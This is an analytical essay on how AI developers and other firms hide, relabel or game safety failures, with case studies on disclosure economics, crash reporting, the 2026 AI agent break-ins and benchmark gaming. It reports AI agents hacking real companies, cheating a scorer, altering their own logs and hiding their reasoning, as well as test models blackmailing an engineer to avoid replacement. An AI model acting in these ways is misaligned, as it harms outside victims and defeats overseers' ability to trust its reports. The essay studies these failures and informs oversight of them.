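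Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues for parental controls and safeguards against documented harms, because blanket bans cut children off from useful tools. The argument is persuasive for a chatbot that helps with homework but less so for one that acts as a devoted companion, since the conversations a teenager values may be the same ones that cause harm.

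Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection on October 12, 2026, and said that it would close the platform if no suitable buyer appeared. The evidence doesn't establish that losing its teenage users caused the bankruptcy. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company's statement, cites legal, regulatory and operational difficulties. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing that also lists high costs as a cause, and Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, emphasises how much cash the company was losing. Shutting out minors could not protect the company from lawsuits over harm that had already happened.

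### Google's limits on pictures and politics

In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini chatbot posted historical pictures it had made, including some of Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. In response, Google stopped Gemini from making any images of people. Most images of people had embarrassed nobody, so the ban was far broader than the fault. But users could easily switch to another image generator, and Google used the time to prepare a better model. Google began restoring the feature that August, starting with paying customers.

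Google's restriction on election questions is harder to defend. Before the 2024 elections, Google stopped Gemini from answering many questions about candidates and voting, and pointed users to Google Search. The restriction was still in place in March 2025, four months after the American presidential election, although rival chatbots were answering such questions. It covered easy questions as well as contentious ones, so it excluded more than the questions Gemini handled badly.

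Google Search was not clearly a safer alternative either, given how search engines did in NPR's test, though the chatbots of 2024 may have done worse. The restriction probably did protect Google's reputation, because readers will blame Google if Gemini repeats a false story, but can blame the site that published it if a search page links to it.

### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can avoid all difficult users by not releasing a model. Mills (November 2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest models could be safely released. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some favoured keeping future models for internal use, and others thought the companies should stop training new ones.

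There is a good case that this would be justified restraint. Mills's sources said that the models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid or misrepresented their reasoning. If so, the companies would be withholding something they can't yet make safe. They would also give up a great deal of revenue, so fear of embarrassment is unlikely to be their main motive. However, the sources are anonymous and outsiders can't repeat the tests.

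Scientists and businesses would lose the most from being excluded. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and other researchers would like the same help. For now they can use the released models, which are weaker but still very capable. Mills also describes a compromise in which the companies would keep their most powerful models internal but offer outsiders products for fields such as science and mathematics. Exclusion would do more harm if the gap between internal and public models widened.

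A surgeon who turns a patient away can no longer harm that patient by operating, but a developer that keeps a model internal goes on using it, and it can still cause harm. The model that broke into Hugging Face had not been released, and neither had the one that filed the visa applications. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

However, keeping a model internal makes its failures much harder to see. Customers can't post screenshots of them, and outside researchers can't test the model without the company's permission. The company would then have less to fear from bad publicity when its models were most dangerous.

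The extent of a company's restraint is therefore a better sign of its purpose than the decision not to release. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more security work. Delaying training also delays the company's own use of the model, not only its sales, and so reduces what can go wrong inside the company as well.

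## Hiding failures, relabelling them or not looking for them

In theory, a company shouldn't benefit from keeping quiet about a failure. Sanford Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that customers who think carefully will treat silence as bad news.

Suppose every developer has tested its product for safety, the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and customers pay in proportion to the score they expect. If nobody publishes, customers assume the average, 50, so every developer with a score above 50 publishes. Customers then work out that the developers that haven't published average 25, so those above 25 publish too. This continues until every developer except the worst has something to gain by publishing.

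For this to happen, developers must be able to prove their scores cheaply, and customers must infer that a withheld score is probably low. People often fail to make that inference. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Jin, Luca and Martin ran a laboratory game in which one player could reveal a score or withhold it and another had to guess it. Players withheld low scores, and the players guessing overestimated them.

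### When ignorance is a good excuse

The argument also assumes that customers know there is a score to reveal. Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) dropped this assumption. A developer that has never run the test can't prove that it hasn't, so a developer with a bad result can pass for one that never ran it.

If only 75% of developers have run the test, those with scores above 33 publish and the rest stay silent. Half of the silent developers are hiding scores that average about 17, and the other half have no score and are worth 50 on average. Customers value a silent developer at 33, so developers with lower scores prefer to stay silent. If 96% of developers have run the test, the cut-off falls to about 17. Silence still lowers customers' valuation of a developer, but by less when they think it may not know its score.

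A law could require developers to publish whatever they know. Steven Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, studied how such a duty affects the incentive to look for information. In the example, without the duty, an untested product is worth 33 and a tested one about 56 on average, because its developer can publish a good score and hide a bad one. With the duty, a developer stays silent only if it has no score to publish, so an untested product is worth 50. A tested one is also worth 50 on average, so testing no longer raises the expected price. A developer that suspects its product is worse than average will therefore prefer not to test it.

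Shavell still favoured the duty for sellers. If customers can use the information, they will pay more for a product that comes with it, so the seller has a reason to look for it. This argument is weaker for AI, because most of the people harmed in the incidents Li and colleagues examined were not users and so had no influence on the price. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, see the same danger in AI laws. If a company must report only what comes up in a risk assessment, and no rule sets how thorough the assessment must be, the company has a reason to do a poor one or none.

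### Sicker patients, smaller factories and more scans

New York's hospitals filled in the forms used to adjust their own surgeons' death rates for patient risk. Green and Wintfeld (1995), in *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons*, found that the share of bypass patients recorded as having chronic lung disease rose from 6.9% in 1989 to 17.4% in 1991. Recorded heart failure rose from 1.7% to 7.6%, and kidney failure from 0.4% to 2.8%. If the extra entries raise a surgeon's expected death rate from 3% to 4%, her risk-adjusted death rate falls by a quarter without any change in how she operates.

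Green and Wintfeld estimated that this could account for about two fifths of the fall in the state's risk-adjusted death rate. Some of the new entries were surely accurate, because staff had little reason to fill in the forms carefully before anyone published the results.

Companies can also remove a problem from the public record by falling below a reporting threshold. American factories must publish their releases of listed toxic chemicals, but only for chemicals they use in large quantities, typically more than 10,000 or 25,000 pounds a year. A factory that cuts its use from 10,100 pounds to 9,900 can stop reporting, and its releases then seem to have fallen to zero. In *What Do We Really Know?*, Lori Bennear (2008) estimated that factories dropping below the threshold could explain up to 40% of the apparent fall in toxic releases in Massachusetts. A factory just under the threshold may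 have got there honestly, by using less of the chemical, but its public record still shows a much larger improvement than it made.

The clearest measurement of surveillance bias comes from a study of hospitals that scan surgical patients for blood clots. *Evaluation of Surveillance Bias and the Validity of the Venous Thromboembolism Quality Measure* (Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues, 2013) compared 2,786 American hospitals. The quarter that scanned least did 32 scans per 1,000 patients and reported 5 clots after risk adjustment, compared with 167 scans and 13.5 clots in the quarter that scanned most. Hospitals that did more to prevent clots also had worse reported clot rates. Some hospitals may have scanned more because their patients had more clots for reasons the risk adjustment missed. Still, a patient who chose a hospital for its low clot rate might well have picked one that rarely scanned.

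### Crash reports from Cruise and Tesla

Cruise, the robotaxi firm, lost far more by not telling regulators about part of a crash than it could have lost by disclosing it. On October 2, 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise's staff knew about the dragging by the next morning. They showed regulators a video of the crash but didn't point out the dragging, and internet problems interrupted some of the showings. Cruise's written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, also left it out.

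California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later and said that the company had misrepresented its safety. Cruise later agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA, and another $500,000 to settle a criminal charge over the false report. Losing its permits mattered much more than these payments. Cruise's chief executive resigned, and in December 2024 its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxis. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate blamed poor judgment and hostility towards regulators, and did not find that staff had set out to deceive. The omission was unlikely to stay hidden in any case, because the victim was in hospital and the car had filmed everything.

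Tesla's case is more about what a company can know. In April 2024, NHTSA reported that Tesla was unaware of many crashes involving its Autopilot driver-assistance system. Its cars mostly sent crash data only when an airbag or similar device had gone off, which happens in about 18% of police-reported crashes, and they could send nothing if the crash broke the antenna or there was no mobile signal. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla crash reports that had arrived months late. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. Tesla had also asked NHTSA to keep the company's written descriptions of crashes confidential.

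A carmaker with better data links will report more crashes from equally safe cars, so NHTSA warns against using the reports to compare companies. Tesla didn't need to hide crashes that its cars didn't transmit to it, but because it designed the cars, it had some choice about how much it would learn.

### The break-ins of 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an attack by an autonomous AI agent. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was safe. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alarm on July 19. OpenAI found evidence on July 20 that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly on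 July 21.

In that statement, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This is consistent with the July 19 alarm, which came about a week after the attack and three days after Hugging Face had announced it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had earlier missed, or failed to act on, signs that its models were escaping from their test environments.

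OpenAI's first explanation of the motive was also incomplete. It said that the models had attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. It then gave two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. The groups found that the agents could already produce the answers by cheating, and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that the cheating would look legitimate. About 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and some worked on altering the logs of their own actions. Even an honest developer may therefore not know what happened if it relies on such logs to learn about its failures.

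OpenAI asked the two groups to cover only July 7 to 13, so the main account of the earlier warning signs comes from OpenAI itself. As Forlini points out, OpenAI also didn't publish the instructions it had given the agents. Those instructions would help outsiders judge how far the agents had departed from their task.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began searching its test records on July 23 and had found three break-ins by the next day. The testing firm Irregular had built the tests, in which a model had to break into a fictional company. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they had been given it by mistake. One model attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one and extracted several hundred rows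 of its data. Another published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic reached two of the three victims before it published, and neither had noticed the break-in.

Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found that six were involved in the break-ins, a rate of about 1 in 23,500. Few disclosures of AI failures include enough information to calculate a rate. This one was too low, though, because the search had missed some records. In August, while preparing files for METR, Anthropic found a fourth break-in, from January. It then scanned about 481 million records, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. Even so, it was slow to detect the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

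Anthropic also changed its description of the break-ins. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the setup was more at fault than the models' aims and judgment, mainly because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew this description in September. When its researchers reran part of the most worrying case with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model usually went on attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blamed recklessness and biased reasoning, and said it shouldn't have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs. The first label was more flattering, but Anthropic's explanation that it had wanted to publish quickly is plausible, and nobody forced it to publish the correction.

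Anthropic has been less forthcoming about how the network was monitored. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unusual activity before July 23, and who was supposed to check the network logs. A follow-up letter from his office complained that Anthropic's reply had not addressed this. Anthropic had said in July that neither company knew about the open internet connection, but someone could still have seen odd traffic and ignored it.

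On August 4, OpenAI (2026) disclosed another case, in which one of its models had broken into a real website during one of Irregular's tests. OpenAI had learned of the break-in from Irregular. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had also caught models from OpenAI and another developer going beyond the limits of a test. Its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the test began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. The institute's record was far better than any of the developers', which suggests that they could have found their own cases much sooner.

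Meta confirmed a break-in that week. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*, credits the news site The Information with the first report and says Meta promised a full account once it had the facts. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, calls the company's statement brief and vague. Google's models had broken into three companies in May, again during tests by Irregular. Kerns (2026) reports in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that Google confirmed this in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* published the story. Google had kept quiet for months, according to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026).

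Dye's model explains part of this sequence. Before July, few outsiders had reason to think that a developer might have a break-in to report, so a developer lost nothing by staying silent. Once OpenAI and Anthropic had come forward, outsiders could suspect other developers too, particularly those that used the same testing firm. That suspicion made Anthropic search, but it apparently didn't make Google speak before journalists had the story. A developer that has announced nothing may have searched thoroughly and found nothing, or it may never have looked.

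### Whether candour is punished

Anthropic had been criticised for candour before. In May 2025 it published a 120-page report on its model Claude Opus 4. In one test, the model worked at a fictional company and learned from emails that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. It frequently threatened to reveal the affair. *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) describes alarmed headlines and a backlash on social media, where some people said the results made them distrust both the model and the company.

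She worried that other companies would respond by disclosing less. Her examples don't show this, because they came earlier. By April, Google had published a thin safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks late, and OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without one. But the backlash was unfair to Anthropic in one respect. The headlines were about Claude because Anthropic was the company that had tested for this behaviour, and other companies' models behaved similarly when tested. In June 2025, Anthropic's researchers published *Agentic Misalignment*, which put models from several developers through a version of the same test. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail 96% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so 80% of the time.

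Lawsuits probably deter companies from disclosing AI failures more than headlines do. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, hoped that companies would contribute to it. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026), he explains why they mostly haven't. A victim suing for damages has to establish a harm, and a court can order a company to hand over its own record of harms. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar cases waiting.

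Companies collect complaints and bug reports, which McGregor calls "incident analogues" because they serve some of the same purposes as incident reports without mentioning harm. He advises companies to have their lawyers translate incidents into engineering requirements. This might well make products safer, but it would also leave outsiders with less information, since a list of requirements doesn't show who was hurt.

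Arnold and Llerena argue that OpenAI may not have been legally obliged to report the Hugging Face attack, because state laws mostly require reports only when people are hurt or the damage is enormous. They add that while reporting is voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. Anthropic's long report gave Casar material for detailed questions, while critics had much less to draw on in Meta's short statement.

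Employees may also be punished for candour. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job.

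Both accounts could be partly true. A company can have good reasons to control what information staff share outside it, and can also enforce the rules more strictly against people who embarrass it. Outsiders can't tell whether that happened here without seeing the messages. But the effect on other staff doesn't depend entirely on who is right. An employee who sees colleagues lose their jobs after a dispute over contact with an outside evaluator may decide to say less to the next evaluator. The three said in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

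Companies have also gained something from disclosing failures. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration, although it was OpenAI that included his thanks in its own statement. METR said that OpenAI's release of the agents' records set an excellent precedent. In its July report, Anthropic praised OpenAI and listed how its own incidents differed, including that it had found them by searching. A detailed disclosure also raises the standard for rivals. Casar's office cited OpenAI's full technical report when it pressed Anthropic for more.

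Silence was damaging too, since Google got a headline about keeping quiet as well as one about hacking. Some of the damage fell on the whole industry. Patrick Moorhead, a technology analyst, told Osmonbekov that trust in the leading models had eroded and that customers were giving security more weight when choosing a supplier. If customers trust every developer less, the candid ones don't bear all the damage.

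On balance, disclosing a failure seems to benefit a company when the story is likely to come out anyway. OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent while Hugging Face was investigating the attack. Anthropic's decision is better evidence of a willingness to disclose, because its victims hadn't noticed, although Irregular would have known. A failure that nobody outside the company could discover would be a harder test, because the legal risk gives the company a strong reason to write nothing down. Such a case would also leave little evidence of how companies behave.

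### From a harm to a database entry

Most failures never reach the incident databases, even when nobody hides them. Somebody has to notice the harm and realise that an AI system was involved, which the companies that Anthropic's models broke into had failed to do. They then have to tell a journalist, who has to think it's worth a story. The database has to pick up the story, and an editor or a program has to decide that it counts. If half the cases passed each of these five steps, only about 3% would be recorded.

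The steps also favour some harms over others. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, note that databases built from news contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English. They separate the number of recorded incidents into three parts:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × chance that a harm is recorded

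Suppose that an AI system causes harm half as often per use, but its use doubles and journalists become three times as likely to report its failures. An incident database will then record three times as many incidents, even though the system has become safer.

The number of recorded failures can also depend on how much organisations disclose. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two cases for 2024 and between about 10,000 and 110,000 for 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from three entries that each covered many people, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about its own users. Most of those people would not have been counted if the companies and professional bodies concerned had said nothing.

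Classification adds further errors. The OECD's automated monitor seems to have recorded Meta's break-in twice. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) classifies it as harm to property, while OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) says no damage occurred. Anyone who counts the entries without merging them will get two incidents, and anyone who counts only harmful incidents will get one or none, depending on which entry they keep.

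### What companies tell their investors

Securities filings don't depend on news coverage, and the law punishes misleading statements in them. These filings have improved by the measure that Allmendinger and colleagues used. For 68% of incidents in 2022, companies did not name the relevant type of risk either before or after the event. That share fell to 26% in the first half of 2026. For discrimination and offensive content that harmed whole groups of people, it fell from 85% before 2024 to 3% since then.

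But a company can name a type of risk and still disclose very little. Where companies had already named the risk, they left the passage unchanged after 45% of incidents and made only general changes after another 44%. Meta, for example, added AI agents to its list of risks without acknowledging that the risk had already materialised. A warning that something could go wrong technically counts as disclosure, but it can mislead readers if it has already gone wrong.

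Companies may also name every risk they can think of. After the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, issued guidance on cybersecurity in 2011, companies began to list cyber risks whether or not they were especially exposed, and the lists became worse at predicting breaches. To check for something similar in AI, Allmendinger and colleagues randomly shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents within a year. Companies had named the risk in advance for 62% of real system failures, compared with 54% after the shuffling, so their warnings matched their actual failures only slightly better than chance.

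For harms to society, the result was the opposite. Companies had named these risks in advance for 1% of incidents, compared with 29% after shuffling, so the omission is systematic. In November 2024, for example, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%. Alphabet's filings didn't cover that kind of harm before or after. The law requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, and a few Turkish news outlets probably don't matter much to Alphabet's investors, so the omission needn't be concealment. The researchers could see only what companies disclosed, and can't say whether such incidents cost the companies nothing or had costs they didn't disclose.

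Tesla did best of the large companies. It had named the relevant risk before 93% of its incidents, compared with 41% for Meta. But Tesla's crash reports reached NHTSA months late. A general warning that driver assistance may lead to accidents protects Tesla against angry shareholders without requiring it to find out how many accidents happened. Mining companies, by contrast, had to include their actual safety records in their filings, and research that Allmendinger and colleagues cite found that injuries in American mines then fell.

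## Tuning systems to public benchmarks

A benchmark gives a developer less freedom than a securities filing does, because every system faces the same tasks. A developer can still raise its score without improving its product. It can submit many versions of a system and publish only the best result, or train the system on the test questions or close copies of them. It can also tune the system's answers to please whoever marks them, or report only the tests that went well. Some of this happens unintentionally. For example, popular test questions circulate on the web and end up in training data unless someone filters them out.

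### The best of 27 versions

Any score based on a sample of users or questions is partly luck. Suppose that a developer makes 27 equally good versions of a chatbot and tests each on a different sample of users. Each score is the true quality plus a random error, and the standard error is the typical size of that error. A single version has only about a 2% chance of scoring more than two standard errors too high, but the chance that at least one of the 27 does so is nearly half. On average,

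best score = true score + m × standard error

where m depends on the number of versions. It is 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. The best of 27 will therefore score about two standard errors too high on average, and the developer gets most of that benefit from the first ten.

Real versions also differ in quality, so the highest score reflects quality as well as luck. Suppose true quality varies between versions with a standard deviation of 15 points, and each score has a standard error of 10. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(15² + 10²), or about 18, and the best of 27 versions would score about 36 points above the average version. About 25 of those points are real and 11 are luck, so with a fresh sample of users its lead would fall to about 25 points.

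### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where a user asks a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Its operators, whose organisation is now called Arena, turn the votes into scores with a formula similar to the one for rating chess players:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) ÷ 400))

A 20-point lead means that a model wins about 53% of the time, and a 100-point lead means about 64%.

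*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company with models on the leaderboard, and they began the study because they thought Arena was showing one of those models too rarely. To find unreleased models, they collected 5,800 contests between January and March 2025 and recorded the anonymous models' answers about their identity. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Arena let developers see the private scores without publishing them.

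The researchers then tried the method themselves. They submitted the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. The 17-point gap is unremarkable, because each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. That implies a standard error of about 11, so two identical models would differ by 12 points on average. The experiment shows how easily luck can move a model past its rivals in a crowded ranking. With a standard error of about 11, the best of 27 equally good versions would score about 22 points too high.

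The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine models ranked between them. A 38-point gap is harder to attribute to chance, though the paper presents these scores as the extremes of what the researchers observed.

The paper's simulation is weaker evidence. In one place the paper puts the gain from testing ten versions at about 100 points, and in another it puts the gain from 20 versions at about 50. The result depends almost entirely on how much the versions vary, and Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the amount of variation arbitrarily. Arena's own estimate was a gain of about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes came in. That estimate is reasonable for the part of the gain that is due to luck. Arena regards the rest as real improvement, and The Decoder quotes Arena's operators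 as saying that if testing helps developers satisfy millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". The two sides disagree less about statistics than about whether a model that wins more votes is a better model.

Singh and colleagues also disagreed with Arena about access. They called the private testing an undisclosed policy that favoured a few companies, and found no academic lab using it. Arena replied that it had published its policy in March 2024 and that anyone could submit private versions if Arena had capacity to test them. It had tested nine for Cohere in 2025 alone, counting models that handle images.

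The other advantage is data, since a developer whose models appear in more contests collects more of the users' questions. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in 34% of contests, while no model from the start-up Reka ever exceeded 3.3%. Arena answered that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience. It also complained that the researchers had put the share of open models at 8.8%, when the true figure was 40.9%. The 8.8% covers only fully open-source models, and adding those with downloadable weights brings the researchers' total to 38.6%, so the two sides mostly disagreed about which models to call open.

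The questions are useful for training because users repeat themselves. Of the questions from December 2024, 7.3% came back word for word in January. To measure the benefit, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model on mixtures containing different amounts of Arena data. They compared the copies with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult questions from Arena users, and also gave them MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

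| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against Llama on Arena questions | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, which is the paper's much-quoted 112% gain. Arena pointed out that a language model, not people, had judged these answers, so the figure doesn't apply directly to the live leaderboard. That is fair, although rankings on these 500 questions closely match Arena's. The MMLU column suggests that the training taught the model little except how to do well on Arena. But a multiple-choice test would miss some improvements in conversation, so users might still have preferred the retrained model outside Arena.

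Arena has since changed some of its rules. In its reply, it promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. The rules of April 30, 2026, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), treat the score of any privately tested model as preliminary, regardless of the number of versions, but require only "enough" new votes. Developers that launch a model on Arena before its general release must confirm in writing that it is the version they will release. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 models had almost stopped appearing, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired.

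Under the new rules, developers can still test several private versions, withdraw them and receive the users' conversations. The rules should remove most of the luck from a published score, but developers keep the advantage of choosing the version voters like best.

### Pleasing the judge

Meta's Llama 4 entry shows that voters like long answers with plenty of emoji. In April 2025 an experimental version reached second place on Arena's leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, Meta had labelled the version as experimental, but many users assumed it was the one they could download. The public version gave shorter, plainer answers without all the emoji. Arena released more than 2,000 of the contests to show the difference. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer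 that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

Long, cheerful answers may be better for some users, but Meta didn't release the version voters preferred, so the high score didn't help anyone choosing a model.

US airlines found a similar weakness in the government's measure of their punctuality. Since 1987 the government has published the share of each large airline's flights that arrive less than 15 minutes late. Arriving 14 minutes late instead of 16 makes a flight count as punctual, though passengers hardly notice the difference. Forbes, Lederman and Tombe (2015), in *Quality Disclosure Programs and Internal Organizational Practices*, used the time each plane touched down to predict how late it would reach the gate. If an airline was gaming the measure, its planes that were predicted to arrive about 15 minutes late should have taxied in unusually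 fast.

Staff at some airlines gamed the government's on-time ranking, so flights bunched just inside the cutoff for counting as on time. These airlines paid staff bonuses that depended on the ranking. Continental had begun paying every employee $65 for each month it finished near the top. All airlines were scored the same way, but managers differed in how strongly they tied staff pay to the score. An AI developer that rewards its engineers for a leaderboard position should expect similar gaming.

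Automatic marking has quirks too. Many benchmarks, for example, give no credit for admitting ignorance, so a model scores higher by guessing. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming ability, a system tries to fix 500 real faults in open-source software. Each fix passes if it satisfies automatic tests, which can miss mistakes. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests for half of the faults. The top five systems' scores then fell by an average of 14.56 percentage points, and all of the top 30 changed rank.

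METR (2026) compared the automatic tests with a stricter standard, review by people who maintain such software, and concluded that a naive reading of the scores can overestimate how useful these systems are. This can happen even if developers didn't set out to exploit the weak tests, because training a system to pass tests rewards it for any fix that passes, including a bad one.

### Training on the test

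The best-known study of leaked answers, *Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003), looked for cheating by teachers in Chicago's elementary schools, using pupils' answers to standardised tests from 1993 to 2000. It relied on two signs. The first was a class whose scores jumped one year and fell back the next, since pupils who have learned something should keep most of it. The second was a suspicious pattern of answers, such as a block of identical answers from many pupils in the same class, or pupils who got hard questions right and easy ones wrong. A teacher who fills in a few answers on each sheet after the test will produce both signs.

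Either sign can appear by chance, but the two rarely appear together in a class without cheating. Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4% to 5% of classrooms each year. The true share is probably higher, because their method misses subtler help, such as giving students a few extra minutes. Cheating also became more common when fairly small changes raised the stakes of the test.

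In 2002 Chicago retested more than 100 classes under supervision to check a method for detecting teachers who cheated on their students' tests. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2003) reports that scores fell sharply in the classes suspected of cheating, while classes with equally large gains but no suspicious answers kept their gains. A large gain alone was therefore poor evidence of cheating, but retesting could distinguish good teachers from dishonest ones.

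AI researchers look for the same kinds of evidence. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examines base models, which have learned to continue text but haven't yet been trained further to become chatbots. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next questions in the test, in order and with the correct answers, and reproduced a typing error. It recited 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and 85% of OpenBookQA, a science quiz. A DeepSeek model recited 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA.

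The researchers then recalculated the average score on 20 benchmarks, counting every recited question as wrong:

| Base model | Original average | With recited questions counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

The correction moved ERNIE from first place to last. It is harsh, because it cuts ERNIE's HumanEval score from 100% to under 4%, and the model could surely have solved some of those problems unaided. But the check catches only word-for-word recitation, so it would miss a model that had learned the answers less exactly. The small corrections for DeepSeek and Hy3 are encouraging, since those models reached almost the same averages without reciting much.

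The same research found signs of leaked answers in a finished system, Kimi K3.1 Pro. One task is to write harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. When the researchers prompted the model to list its instructions, it included the exact range of notes for each of the four voices, which appeared only in the hidden tests. Vocal ranges are fairly standard, so one match could be a coincidence. But while working normally, the model produced hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor.

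Close copies of test questions are harder to keep out of training data than exact copies. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of the model Olmo 3, all of which is public. They looked for items that are worded differently from a test question but would teach a model how to solve it. They found at least one such item for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a harder set. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these copies.

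To measure the effect, they trained models on data in which 4 of every 10,000 items were rewritten questions from one half of MuSR, a reasoning test. That was roughly the rate at which they had found such copies in Olmo's data. Scores on the other half of MuSR rose by 10 to 11 points. In related experiments, the gains mostly didn't carry over to similar tests. But the effect varied between benchmarks, and the researchers had found no copies of MuSR in Olmo's data, so Olmo's published scores may not be inflated by that much. Olmo's developers weren't trying to game the benchmarks. A developer that collects enough programming exercises will collect some that resemble the test.

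### How much of a score survives

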